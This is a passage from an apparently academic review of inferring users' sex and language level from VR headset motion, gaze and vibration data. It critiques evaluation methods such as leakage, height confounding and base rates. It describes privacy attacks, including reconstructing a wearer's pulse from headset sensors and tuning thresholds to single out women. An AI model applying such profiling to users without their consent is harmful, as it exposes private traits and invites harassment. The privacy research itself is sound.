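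*VR ProfiLens* is informative about everyday risk mainly because it recorded people in apps that are really used and inferred several of the attributes without any hidden test. Its participants and sessions were less typical. All 20 participants were between 20 and 40, had a graduate education, and came from computer science or electrical engineering. Each supplied three to four hours of data in total, from much the same activities. A model might do worse on a more varied population, or better with hundreds of hours of recordings from one person.

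Beat Saber is the only game that both this study and the survey study cover. Jarin and colleagues report an F1 of 94 for gender, while the survey study correctly inferred the sex of 63% of players. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but with classes of nearly equal size, that difference cannot explain such a large gap. If the 11 men in the smaller study happened to be clearly taller than the 9 women, a height threshold alone would have separated most of them. The survey result is probably the safer guide for someone playing at home, since it comes from many more people using their own equipment.

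The bias may run the other way for gaze. Gaze was the weakest of the four sensor groups for nearly every attribute, yet in the escape room the direction players looked was enough to reveal a language. One reason for the weak results could be that Jarin and colleagues summarised eye position and rotation over one second, which discards the order of the movements and leaves room for only a few fixations.

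The other reason is that their models had no information about what the participants were looking at. In the escape room, the designers could interpret a turn of the head because they knew that the Russian word was on that part of the wall. The developer of a commercial app also knows what is on display and can store it alongside the sensor data. A game set in a street with shop signs in several languages would give its developer much the same evidence as the apple puzzle, even if nobody had planned it as a test.

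## How to tell a real prediction from an artefact

The two Beat Saber studies can't both reliably show how well a model would guess a stranger's sex. A high score sometimes comes from a flaw in the test, a lopsided sample or luck, and a low score may only mean the model was trained on too few people.

Much of the research that measures these problems comes from medicine, where researchers use phones, voice recordings and motion sensors to tell patients from healthy people. Their data look a lot like headset data, with a few dozen people, many recordings of each, and one label per person.

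### Recognising the person instead of the attribute

Suppose a researcher pools the windows from 20 people and sets aside a random tenth for testing. Everyone then has windows in both the training and test sets. If a model can match a test window to participant 7, it only has to repeat the label on participant 7's training windows, say "female". It would be right even if men and women moved in exactly the same way. Researchers call this identity confounding. It is a form of evaluation leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training.

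Headset data make this shortcut easy. In *BehaVR*, Jarin and colleagues picked the right person out of 20 around 80% of the time, using only about four seconds of body motion.

Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, measured how much the shortcut can inflate a score. They recorded 20 autistic children and 20 other children reaching for a bottle, 40 times each, and trained models to tell the two groups apart. When they split the movements at random, the models were right every time, even with only four children in the training data. When they put all of each child's movements in either the training data or the test data, accuracy fell to 75%.

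Other kinds of data show a similar gap. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 20 short stretches of data from each of 30 people, made to resemble recordings of brain activity. Accuracy was 97% with a random split and 71% on people absent from the training data. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same comparison for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. It reports the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing yields 0.5. The AUC was 0.892 with a random split and 0.693 on people absent from the training data.

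Splitting the data by recording used to be a common mistake. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 62 papers that used repeated measurements for diagnosis, and 28 of them had split their data this way.

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to measure how much a model's score depends on recognising individual people. The researcher randomly shuffles the labels between people, giving all of one person's recordings the same new label. The new labels have nothing to do with the illness, so a model trained on them can beat chance only by recognising people. After many shuffles, the researcher compares the resulting scores with the score from the true labels.

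For voice recordings from 22 people, shuffled labels gave AUCs centred on 0.95, and the true labels did no better. The model had learned to recognise voices and little or nothing about Parkinson's disease. Finger-tapping data from 22 people also gave high scores with shuffled labels, but the true labels did clearly better, so the model had also picked up some real signal. Cavallo and colleagues ran the same test on their random split. Every shuffled score was above 50%, and the perfect score with the true labels was not significantly better.

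The remedy is a person-disjoint test, which keeps everyone in the test data out of the training data. It only works if the researcher knows which recordings come from the same person. *IMU-Bench* (2026) describes a set of wrist-motion recordings in which the data for test participant 48 was an exact copy of the data for training participant 46. Gesture-recognition models correctly classified 88% to 100% of that participant's clips, compared with 38% to 88% for the other five test participants. A player with two accounts on a gaming website could likewise end up in both the training and test data.

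Developers often train a model on a large set of unlabelled recordings, so that it learns general patterns, before they train it on the labelled ones. This step can also cause a subtler leak. *IMU-Bench* warns that if the unlabelled set includes the test participants, scores rise even though no labels have leaked.

*A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026), a paper on measuring blood pressure, argues that whether it is an error to have the same people in the training and test data depends on the claim. A split that would invalidate a claim about new people may be fine for comparing methods within one group. That is reasonable for something that changes, such as blood pressure or stress, because a company may want to follow a known user over time. The argument matters less for sex or personality. If a user's label is in the training data, the user or someone else has already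 disclosed it, so the privacy question is about everyone else.

### Counting windows as people

Twenty people who each supply 300 one-second windows produce 6,000 windows, but the model does not face 6,000 separate tests. If it mistakes a short man for a woman in one window, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such data are worth with this formula:

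effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of windows, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between the model's correctness on one window and its correctness on another from the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the 6,000 windows are equivalent to 6,000 / 150.5, or about 40 independent observations. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 20, one per person.

The margin of error of an accuracy score depends on the number of independent observations. For an accuracy of 70%, it is about one percentage point with 6,000 observations and 14 points with 40. In the Beat Saber study, results for 45 of the 50 attributes were highly significant when Nair and colleagues counted each recording as an observation, but only 33 were when they counted each player as one.

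The simplest solution is to combine each person's windows into one prediction and calculate accuracy over people. If a model is right about 14 of 20 people, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is wide, from about 46% to 88%, because the sample is so small.

A researcher who wants to keep the score per window can use a bootstrap by person instead. A program draws people at random from the test data, with repeats allowed, takes all of each person's windows, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand rounds, the spread of the scores gives the interval. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* used this method for the drop in AUC caused by separating people properly. The estimated drop was 0.20, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.33, so the size of the leak's effect is uncertain.

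Some researchers use the differences in score between rounds of cross-validation as their margin of error. That margin is too narrow because the rounds share most of their training data, as *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) notes.

Publishing the score for each person also helps, because some people may be much more or less exposed than the average suggests. In the brain-activity example from *Model validation in machine learning*, overall accuracy was 71%, but accuracy for individuals ranged from 50% to 95%.

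### Scores that need no data

Always guessing the same answer can produce a high or low F1 score depending on how researchers calculate it, as with the "organised" scores in *VR ProfiLens*.

If a share q of people give the more common of two answers, always guessing that answer gives an F1 of 2q / (1 + q) for that class and zero for the other, so the average over both classes is q / (1 + q). For example, if 17 of 20 people give the same answer, the F1 for that class is 0.92 and the average is 0.46.

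| Share giving the most common answer | F1 for that answer | F1 averaged over both answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 67% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 85% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.47 |

A fixed threshold for a "good" F1 score is a bad idea because, when two-thirds of the participants share a label, always guessing that label scores 0.80, the level that Jarin and colleagues class as high risk. Their results for stress may be an example. Of the 17 people who answered that question, 13 reported stress, so always guessing "stressed" would score 0.87 if the model was predicting that answer. The published scores from body motion range from 0.81 to 0.90.

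Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the group sizes and the score of a constant guess alongside the model's score. They can also use balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class. With two classes, a constant guess scores 50% on this measure, however uneven the groups are.

### Many chances to be lucky

A model that guesses at random between two equally common answers has about a 5.8% chance of being right about at least 14 of 20 people. That risk is tolerable for a single test, but *VR ProfiLens* covers 29 attributes in seven groups of apps, which makes 203 comparisons for each type of sensor. If a model guessed at random once per person in each comparison, it would get at least 14 of 20 right in about 12 of them.

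Lucky results also tend to come in clusters. If several attributes happen to divide the same 20 people in similar ways, a model that predicts one of them by luck will predict the others too. The results then seem to support each other, but they all come from the same coincidence.

The strictest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 203 comparisons and 20 people, a model would have to be right about at least 18 of them to pass. With the 50 attributes of the Beat Saber study, the threshold is p = 0.001. Going by the published p-values, 23 attributes pass, but sex (p = 0.006) and languages (p = 0.005) do not.

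That correction is strict because it is designed to prevent even one false positive. A common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted results below 5%. It would keep 40 of the 50 attributes, including sex and languages.

The same kind of luck can inflate results when researchers choose a model by its test score. Suppose someone tests ten models that do no better than a coin flip on the same 20 people and publishes the best result. If the models make unrelated errors, there is a 45% chance that at least one gets 14 or more people right.

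Choosing features before separating training from test data is just as risky. Hand tracking produced 1,820 features per window in *VR ProfiLens*. Even if none had a real link to an attribute, about 18 would be associated with it at p < 0.01 by chance. If a researcher picks those 18 using all 20 people and only then splits the data, the test participants' labels have already influenced the choice of features, even if no person appears in both the training and test sets.

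Nested cross-validation prevents scores from being inflated by choosing and testing a model on the same people. With 20 people, a researcher might set four aside, use only the other 16 to choose features and settings, and then test the finished model on the four. The researcher repeats this until everyone has been in the test group once. Jarin and colleagues chose their two types of classifier after an initial comparison of performance. If that comparison used the same 20 people as the final test, the published scores are probably a little too high.

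Choosing settings also requires a person-disjoint split. When Cavallo and colleagues chose settings using a split with the same children on both sides, accuracy on new children was only 58%, not significantly better than chance. It was 75% when they used a person-disjoint split both to choose settings and to test the model. The overlapping split had favoured settings that were good for recognising individual children.

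### Height, hardware and recruitment

Even a clean split cannot remove a confounder, which is something that differs between the groups and also shows up in the recordings. Height is an obvious confounder in headset data. If the men in a sample are on average two standard deviations taller than the women, and heights in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a single cut-off halfway between the averages classifies 84% of people correctly. A complicated model that scores 85% on that sample is barely more accurate than the height cut-off.

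Whether height counts as an artefact depends on the attribute being inferred. An attacker can use height to guess sex in almost any population, but a chance link between height and introversion among 20 people will not help predict introversion in another group.

Equipment can produce an artefact in the same way. Nair and colleagues identified a player's controller type with 85% accuracy. If women in a survey tended to own a different headset from men, a model could predict sex from the hardware. Differences in experience can have the same effect.

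Models can also pick up differences between recording sessions. Miller, Han and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time*, found that one minute of training data from the session being tested helped a model identify people more than 30 minutes of data from each of their other sessions did. If a language researcher records beginners one week and advanced students the next, the model might therefore learn to tell which week a recording comes from. Recruitment can cause a similar problem. If most of the women come from a dance class and most of the men from a computer science department, the model may learn to detect dance training instead of sex.

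A simple baseline can expose an artefact. *ADHD-200 Global Competition* describes a contest in which 21 teams tried to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, mostly from brain scans. One team ignored the scans and used only personal characteristics, such as age, gender and IQ, along with where the data came from. It chose correctly among three diagnoses 62.52% of the time, compared with 60.51% for the best entry based on scans.

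*Motif clustering and digital biomarker extraction for free-living physical activity analysis* applies the same check to movement. In one of its datasets, models that used only age and gender distinguished depressed people from others with 62% to 64% accuracy, while models that used only movement reached 62% to 71%. Comparing the movement models only with a 50% baseline would have made the movement data look much more informative than they were.

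Researchers can also control for confounders when planning a study. Cavallo and colleagues matched their two groups on age, gender, IQ and height. A headset study can mix the groups within each session, give everyone the same device, and check whether the model still predicts accurately among people of similar height.

### Another day, another headset

Many studies record each person only once, so their models may rely on how someone stood during that session or how the headset measured the floor height. The clearest evidence on this comes from studies that try to identify individual users.

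Miller and colleagues recorded 232 students in weekly VR classes for eight weeks. A model trained on part of every session and tested on the rest identified the right student 67% of the time. Accuracy fell to 32% when they trained the model on the first six weeks and tested it on the last two.

In a follow-up, *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024) used a different type of model on data from 183 of the same students. With about five minutes of test data, the model identified the students with 72% accuracy within sessions and 49% between sessions. They also trained on one week and tested on another, and estimate that multiclass AUC drops from 86% with a gap of one week to 74% with a gap of seven.

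Models may predict attributes more reliably across sessions than they identify individuals. A person's sex and height don't change from week to week, and a model can predict sex without the small habits that distinguish one woman from another. Only testing on data from a second session can confirm this.

The signal can persist from one day to another. Nair and colleagues identified more than 50,000 Beat Saber players with 94% accuracy, and for almost all of them the training and test recordings came from different days. They had far more data, though, and the players were repeating the same activity.

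Another test is to change the device. The students in the VR classes kept the same headset throughout, and Miller and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this makes identification easier. A result from one app or one group of students also needs checking in another app or group.

*Take it Personally* (2026), a study of detecting emotions with a pulse sensor, shows how to separate the effect of time from the effect of having earlier data from the same person. It splits each participant's data by whole days and compares models trained only on other people, only on that person's earlier days, and on both. The model trained only on other people is the relevant one for guessing a stranger's attributes.

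### What a good score means among real users

A model can pass every test so far and still be wrong most of the time when it flags someone. Take an attribute that 10% of users have, and a model that correctly identifies 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who do not. Among 1,000 users, the results would look like this:

| | Have the attribute (100) | Do not have it (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Model guesses yes | 80 | 180 |
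| Model guesses no | 20 | 720 |

The model guesses "yes" for 260 people and is right about 80 of them, or 31%. The false alarms outnumber the correct guesses because there are so many more people without the attribute. In general, if s is the share of people with the attribute whom the model finds, c is the share of the others whom it correctly rules out, and b is the share of users who have the attribute:

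share of "yes" guesses that are right = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

A test with equal numbers of women and men hides how often "woman" guesses would be wrong in a group with few women. In the Beat Saber study, about 12% of the players who gave their sex were women. If the model was right about 63% of women and 63% of men, only about 19% of its "woman" guesses would be right among players like these.

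How much that matters depends on the use. An advertiser who wants to reach the 10% of people with an attribute may be happy with a list on which 31% have it, about three times the usual share. The other 69% are wrong guesses, which matter more when they lead someone to treat those people differently.

### When studies understate the risk

Academic studies can also underestimate how accurately traits can be inferred, because the studies are small. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* cites a review of 65 studies that inferred traits or health from smartphone data, with a median of 52 participants. A company with millions of users would have much more data to train a model on.

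Cavallo and colleagues measured how performance changed with the number of children in the training data. With 4 or 10, their models did no better than chance on new children. With 20 they reached 61%, and with 39 they reached 75%, with no sign of levelling off. A team that had stopped at ten children might have concluded that movement carried no information about autism. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found signs that models trained on few people hadn't learned the full pattern, and they recommend recruiting more people rather than returning to a random split.

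Simple models can understate the risk too. The 2023 study of VR classes used a random forest on summary statistics, while the 2024 study used a neural network that processed the movements in order. To compare groups of different sizes, both studies estimated how often the model would identify the right person among 30. When the models were tested on sessions they weren't trained on, that figure was 52% in the 2023 study and 68% in the 2024 study, which used only about five minutes of test data. Part of the gain may have come from leaving out students with few recordings.

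More data can also make new features worthwhile. Nair and colleagues argue that height and arm length are enough to tell tens or even hundreds of people apart, but not 50,000. At that scale, their model had to use patterns of movement, which they described relative to the blocks players were trying to hit.

Noisy labels pull scores down as well. Suppose a model is right about people's true attribute with probability a, and a share e of the labels are wrong at random. The measured accuracy will be:

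measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that is really right 90% of the time will appear to be right only 74% of the time. This matters most for personality and self-rated language skills, where the labels are least reliable.

A platform could also follow the same user across many apps and sessions, and some users will have stated their sex or language in their profiles, which provides labels for training a model. More data cannot reveal an attribute that does not affect movement, and predictions of rare attributes would still include many false alarms. But a weak result from 20 or 50 people is poor evidence that a large company could do no better.

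### A short checklist

Five questions catch most of the problems in a study that claims to infer sex, language level or personality:

1. Did each person's data stay on one side of the split, including while the researchers chose features and settings?
2. How much better did the model do than always guessing the most common answer, and than a model that knew only height?
3. How often did the whole procedure score as well after the researchers shuffled the labels person by person?
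4. How many people did the model get right, and how wide is the confidence interval around that figure?
5. Did the result hold up in a second session, preferably on another day and with another headset?

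## Predicting sex

Men are taller than women on average, and headset data reveals the wearer's height when they stand. Height is therefore the first explanation to rule out when a study reports that a model can predict sex from movement.

### How far height alone gets

In the earlier example, a height cut-off was right about 84% of people because the averages for men and women were two standard deviations apart. That would be the case if men averaged 176 cm and women 162 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm in each group. These are round figures, but realistic ones for adults in many countries. With equal numbers of men and women, the best cut-off is then 169 cm. In general:

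accuracy = Φ(D / 2s)

Here D is the difference between the two averages, s is the standard deviation within each group, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. With D = 14 and s = 7, the formula gives Φ(1) = 0.84.

A headset measures height less exactly than a tape measure. The escape-room estimates were off by up to 7 cm. If the errors were spread evenly between 7 cm too low and 7 cm too high, the cut-off's accuracy would fall to about 80%. It would fall further for people who sit, because the headset's height would no longer reflect the length of their legs.

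A motion model tested on equal numbers of standing men and women should therefore score above 80 to 84% before we conclude that it detects more than height. The model in the Beat Saber survey study scored 63%, even though its input included the headset's height. It may have made poor use of height because its training data included few women and because players duck and lean during a song.

*VR ProfiLens* exceeded that mark, with an F1 of 94 for gender in Beat Saber, but it had only 20 participants. In a sample that small, height alone can predict sex much more accurately than usual by chance. If a height cut-off is right about 84% of the population, it will be right about at least 19 people in roughly one in seven random samples of 20.

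The cut-off is also less accurate in populations with different average heights. If men and women were both 8 cm shorter on average, a threshold of 169 cm would still classify 98% of women correctly, but it would misclassify more than half of the men. It would also label most children female. A model that has learned height from students on one campus has the same weakness, and testing won't reveal it if all the test participants come from that campus too.

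### Taking height away

Tricomi, Nenna and colleagues (2023) deliberately removed the height reading in *You Can't Hide Behind Your Headset*, which reused recordings from two of their earlier experiments. In the first, 35 people (18 women and 17 men) wore a VR headset and guided a virtual robot arm to pick up a bolt and place it in a box, using either the controller buttons or their own arm movements. In half of the conditions, they also added up numbers and typed the answers on a virtual keyboard. In the second, 34 people (10 women and 24 men) wore augmented reality glasses outdoors and walked to virtual landmarks, pressed buttons in response to coloured objects, or did both at once.

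The VR equipment tracked the head and both controllers, and measured pupil size and how wide the eyes were open, 120 times a second. The glasses tracked only the head, 60 times a second.

Tricomi and colleagues replaced the head's position with two measures of change: how far the head had moved over five readings, and how much higher or lower it was. They treated the controllers in much the same way and converted rotations into turning speeds. Five readings take about 42 milliseconds in the VR data and 83 in the AR data, so the models received only small changes in position, not the head's height above the floor. The researchers did this because shoes and posture change the height reading from one day to the next, which can mislead a model that identifies people. Leaving out height also removes the easiest clue to a person's sex.

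They then calculated more than 100 summary statistics per measurement for every action in every trial and trained four kinds of model. Nobody appeared in both the training and the test data. The scores are F1 averaged over the two classes, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

In VR, models trained on a whole task predicted sex with an F1 score of up to 0.75. Models trained on a single type of action did best when participants pointed a controller at the virtual keyboard, with a score of 0.82. Scores were much lower in AR, at around 0.5 overall and 0.60 for the best action, which was walking while responding to the coloured objects.

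At least in VR, the data still carried some information about sex after height was removed, but it is hard to say how much. Each test group had only seven of the 35 people, so one person made up about 14% of it. The score of 0.82 is also the highest of seven VR actions, and some of its lead over the others is probably luck. The researchers kept only the statistics that a software tool had marked as relevant to the label. They describe this step before the split into training and test data, so the test labels may have influenced which statistics were kept.

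### What was left

Tricomi and colleagues also trained models on one kind of data at a time to find out which sensors mattered. For gender in VR, head and eye data contributed most. Controller data helped mainly when participants were pressing buttons and doing sums at the same time.

The researchers explain these results largely by differences in speed. In their earlier analyses of the same experiments, men finished the robot task faster than women, particularly with the controller buttons, and walked faster outdoors, particularly when they had a second task. The gender models followed a similar pattern, with F1 for button presses in VR about 0.08 higher when participants were also doing arithmetic.

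Speed with a controller may have more to do with practice than with sex, though. If the men in the sample had played more video games, a model could score well on gender by recognising gamers. Tricomi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their age results, suggesting that younger people are more used to joysticks. Practice seems just as likely an explanation here.

Deleting the height reading may still leave some information about body size in the size of each movement. A longer arm moves a controller further for the same turn of the shoulder, and tall people tend to take longer steps. A stricter test would compare men and women of about the same height.

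The models probably did not infer gender from age, because women and men had similar average ages in both experiments. In VR, age was easier to infer than gender. The researchers split the participants, the oldest of whom was 69, into two groups at age 30. The best score was 0.90, when people moved the robot arm by hand while doing sums, and controller data helped most. In AR, where participants were aged 19 to 29 and split at 24, the models did no better than chance. Identifying individuals worked better than inferring age or gender. In VR, the researchers picked the right person out of 30 with an F1 above 0.95.

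Tricomi and colleagues attribute the gap between VR and AR mainly to the eye tracker, which only the VR headset had. They may be right, but the VR recordings also included data from two controllers, and the participants, tasks and proportion of women differed. They acknowledge that their data can't support a direct comparison between the two technologies.

### From one activity to another

A model that depends on how people steer a robot arm may not work in a game. In *Cross-Domain Gender Identification Using VR Tracking Data* (2024), Wang, Moore and colleagues tested whether gender prediction transfers between activities. They used two public datasets, one of people assembling structures in VR and one of people playing a game. The datasets have different participants, so they can't be used to identify individuals across activities, but that doesn't matter for gender, where a model should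 be tested on people it wasn't trained on.

According to a summary by the 3DI Group (2024), a computer science research group at Virginia Tech, inferring gender across the two activities was clearly harder than within one of them. The researchers also found that head position was important, which fits with height being the signal that carries over best between activities. The k-nearest neighbours method was unsuitable. It gives a new recording the label of the most similar recordings in the training data, and when the activities differ, those may be recordings with a similar posture, regardless of who produced them.

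Wearers can also change their behaviour within an activity. In *Vulnerability of machine learning models for gender recognition in Virtual Reality*, Kraiem and Davoust (2026) test gender classifiers under a range of disturbances to the behaviour they rely on. They note that these models often score highly under normal conditions, but very few studies have tested them when behaviour changes. This gap matters particularly for Tricomi and colleagues' result, because a person can slow down far more easily than change their height.

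Few researchers have tried to explain what their gender models use. *YouKnowWho* (2025), which Ibragimov and colleagues list among demographic attacks, presents a gender classifier for XR motion data. Shadin, Ahmed and colleagues designed it to be interpretable, so a person can see which features led to a guess. With such a model, researchers can check whether a high score comes mostly from headset height. Interpretability by itself cannot show whether the same features would be important in another group of people.

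### Can other users tell?

A stranger in a social app can't access a user's sensor data, but they can watch the avatar it drives. The point-light experiments of the 1970s suggest that this might be enough to guess someone's sex. In a more recent experiment with VR data, 53 participants watched neutral avatars that reproduced recorded people's gestures, use of space, or both, and tried to guess personal information about those people.

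The participants did no better than chance at guessing any characteristic except a person's age and whether they were a native speaker of English. The kind of behaviour shown made almost no difference, except for guesses about native English.

This is consistent with the results from trained models, because a neutral avatar can hide a wearer's real proportions, which the sensor stream reveals. It also suggests that casual observers pose a much smaller risk than anyone who can record and analyse the data. Ibragimov and colleagues note that a patient observer could film the avatar and reconstruct its movements with software. Such an observer would pose a risk somewhere between the two.

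### What the eyes add

Researchers have tried to infer gender from eye movements in VR since at least 2019, when Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues published *Privacy-aware eye tracking using differential privacy*. They recorded people's eye movements as they read in VR and tested whether a model could infer their gender, mainly so that they could test a privacy protection against this attack. Tricomi and colleagues describe this as the only earlier evidence of gender profiling with such devices, and note that Steil and colleagues had to add an eye tracker to an older headset. The study had only 20 participants, so it is better evidence that eye movements reveal something about gender than of how much they reveal.

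Gao recorded eye movements in a virtual classroom and classified gender with an average accuracy of more than 70%. The model reached this accuracy after Gao selected features with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature moved a prediction towards one gender or the other. The same model could be used in a privacy attack, but Gao wanted to study how male and female learners differ in VR, and suggests that the findings could help to personalise tutoring.

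Tricomi and colleagues used recordings of pupil size and eye openness, but not of gaze direction. They nevertheless link their gender result to earlier findings that men and women look around a virtual world differently. Head turns might show some of that difference, but pupil size and eye openness can't. The model must have used something else in the eye data, perhaps blinking or the individual differences in pupil size that the researchers deliberately left in.

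Pupil size also changes with light and mental effort. If women and men spent different amounts of time looking at a bright part of the scene, for instance because one group finished faster, that behaviour would cause a difference in pupil size between them.

These scores are all below the 84% for height. Gaze was also a weak predictor in *VR ProfiLens*. It is more useful when height is unavailable, such as when someone sits at a virtual desk.

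### Breathing and heartbeat

*FaceReader* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses signals that require no deliberate movement. Because a headset presses against the forehead and nose, it vibrates a little when breathing widens the nasal passages and when each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels of the face. The headset's motion sensors, an accelerometer and a gyroscope, pick up these vibrations.

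The attack first uses a pair of filters to separate slow vibrations from breathing, at 6 to 30 cycles a minute, from faster ones from the heartbeat, at 48 to 180. Another filter detects stretches in which the wearer moved a lot and suppresses the movement. A neural network then converts the noisy vibrations into clean breathing and pulse curves. Zhang and colleagues trained it on data from people who also wore a breathing belt and an optical pulse sensor, which showed what the clean curves should look like. On a Meta Quest, the breathing and heart rates calculated from the network's output were off by less than one cycle per minute.

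The researchers trained a simple classifier to infer gender from the values in the network's second-to-last layer, which summarise the vibrations. They report that it also worked for people outside its training group.

They also tried what they call adaptive training, in which the attacker adds the target's own recordings to the training data without a label. This pushes the network towards features that do not depend on who is wearing the headset. The test is still fair, because an attacker who wants to profile someone already has that person's recordings.

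The researchers tested 35 people across three headsets while they sat, stood, browsed a web page with controllers, or walked two metres. In one test, the target used a different app or website from the one used to collect the training data, and in another, a second headset of the same model.

| Headset | Men among users | Always guessing "man" | New app, without / with adaptation | Second headset, without / with adaptation |
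|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest | 19 of 27 | 70% | 90.6% / 93.3% | 88.4% / 94.0% |
| HTC Vive Pro Eye | 17 of 25 | 68% | 93.3% / 97.8% | 93.7% / 98.0% |
| Google Cardboard with a phone | 8 of 15 | 53% | 84.6% / 90.3% | 82.2% / 89.1% |

The headline accuracy of "over 93.33%" is for the Quest in a new app, with adaptation. Without adaptation, or with the cheap cardboard headset, accuracy was usually lower but always well above the majority baseline.

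These percentages are calculated from data samples, so they don't show how many people the classifier got right. On the Quest, a 6.7% error rate is equivalent to misclassifying all the data from about two of the 27 users. Only eight of the 27 were women. Even if a model classified all eight correctly, its true success rate among women could be as low as 63%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

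Height would have been a strong baseline here too. In a group that is 70% men, the best height cut-off is right about 86% of the time. The unadapted result for the Quest in a new app is four to five percentage points better, a difference equivalent to about one person's data.

*FaceReader* is interesting because its model had no height reading to use. An accelerometer measures changes in speed, not its distance from the floor. The attack would also work on somebody who sits still and watches a video, while most of the other methods in this section would not.

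The signal may not come only from the heart and lungs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the size of the vibrations may reflect the structure of the face, and the fit of the headset could matter too. They also estimated body fat from the same reconstructed curves, with an error below 4.43%, though from only 10 people. Women have more body fat on average, so the gender classifier may partly have detected body fat. On the Quest, they identified users from the curves with at least 97.8% accuracy, so the curves contain a lot of personal detail.

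The result also doesn't show that a pulse can be detected in every motion recording. Zhang and colleagues read the motion sensors 1,000 times a second on the two dedicated headsets and 203 times a second on the phone. The Beat Saber recordings instead contain positions that the headset had already calculated, 60 to 144 times a second. It would be fairly easy to test whether vibrations this small survive that processing.

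### Samples with few women

Men heavily outnumbered women in Tricomi and colleagues' AR experiment, as they did in the escape room and the Beat Saber survey. Such an imbalance raises the score from always guessing "male", and it also changes what a model learns.

The height example shows how. When there are more men than women, the cut-off that gives the fewest errors overall is no longer halfway between the averages. With the same averages and spread as before, it is:

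cut-off in cm = 169 − 3.5 × ln(number of men / number of women)

The 3.5 is the variance within each group, 49, divided by the difference between the two averages, 14 cm. The threshold for guessing "man" is lower when there are more men.

| Share of men | Best cut-off | Always guessing "man" | Accuracy of the cut-off | Men classified correctly | Women classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
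| 50% | 169 cm | 50% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 70% | 166 cm | 70% | 86% | 92% | 72% |
| 80% | 164 cm | 80% | 89% | 95% | 62% |
| 88% | 162 cm | 88% | 92% | 98% | 50% |

In a group that is 88% men, like the Beat Saber players who gave their sex, a height rule would be 92% accurate but misclassify half of the women. Training a motion model to minimise total errors also favours classifying people as men. Nair and colleagues avoided this bias by drawing equal numbers of training recordings from each sex, and Tricomi and colleagues limited its effect on their scores by averaging F1 over both classes. Neither step adds women to the sample, so if there are only ten, the model learns how women move from at most ten people.

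This could make women in male-dominated games harder to detect than the published accuracies suggest, but it protects them only weakly. An attacker who cares more about finding women than about overall accuracy can move the threshold back to 169 cm, or lower the equivalent threshold in a motion model, and accept misclassifying more men as women.

### Two answers for everyone

Tricomi et al., Zhang et al. and Jarin et al. (in *VR ProfiLens*) sorted all of their participants into men and women. A model trained this way can only output one of those two classes, so it will misclassify every non-binary person, however much data it has. An output close to 50% means only that the evidence for the two classes was about equal, not that the person is non-binary, and a tall woman sitting still might get the same score.

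For transgender users, the likely errors depend on what the model has learned. Gender transition doesn't change adult height, so a model that relies on height will tend to predict "man" for a trans woman who transitioned as an adult. If she described herself as a woman in the survey, the researchers would count that prediction as an error. A model that relies on body fat or movement style might predict differently, since both can change.

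Samples of this size are too small to show whether the model is right about transgender and non-binary users. If one user in a hundred is transgender or non-binary, a random group of 35 has a 70% chance of containing none. A model could reach an overall accuracy of 93% whether it was right about such users or wrong about every one of them.

The difference between a user's body and self-presentation is especially relevant in social VR, where people choose how they appear. *Gender expression and gender identity in virtual reality*, a study by researchers at Uppsala University, used observation and interviews to examine avatars, social interaction and full-body tracking on VRChat. The researchers found that gender expression there was fluid and that cultural background strongly shaped it. Moving differently to suit an avatar could cause errors in a model that relies on movement style, but not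 in one that uses height.

A user who picks an avatar of another gender has usually decided what other people should see. If a model guesses the sex they would have reported in a survey, researchers count that as a success, but it may reveal what the user had left out, possibly to people who would harass them for it.

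## Predicting second-language level

The best evidence of how well someone knows a second language comes from how their eyes move when they read. Researchers have collected nearly all of this evidence with laboratory eye trackers instead of headsets. No body measurement shows second-language level, although height predicts sex well.

### Three questions about language

A person's level in a second language is different from which languages they know and which one they grew up with, though the three are easily confused. A Finn and a Spaniard may have equally good English, while two Finns may differ enormously in how well they know it.

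Headset studies have mostly looked at which languages people know, as Nair and colleagues did in the escape room and Beat Saber studies. The list of attributes that Jarin and colleagues compiled from privacy law, advertising categories and earlier research includes language but not proficiency.

### How reading reveals language level

When people read, most fixations last about a quarter of a second. Readers look longer at words that are long, rare or hard to predict. Researchers measure the last of these with surprisal:

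surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

P is the probability that a language model assigns to the word in that position. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10.

Weaker readers of a language fixate on words for longer, return to earlier words more often, and slow down more for long and rare words. A learner may have to work out a word like "subsequent" and then reread the start of the sentence, whereas someone who has seen it thousands of times recognises it at a glance.

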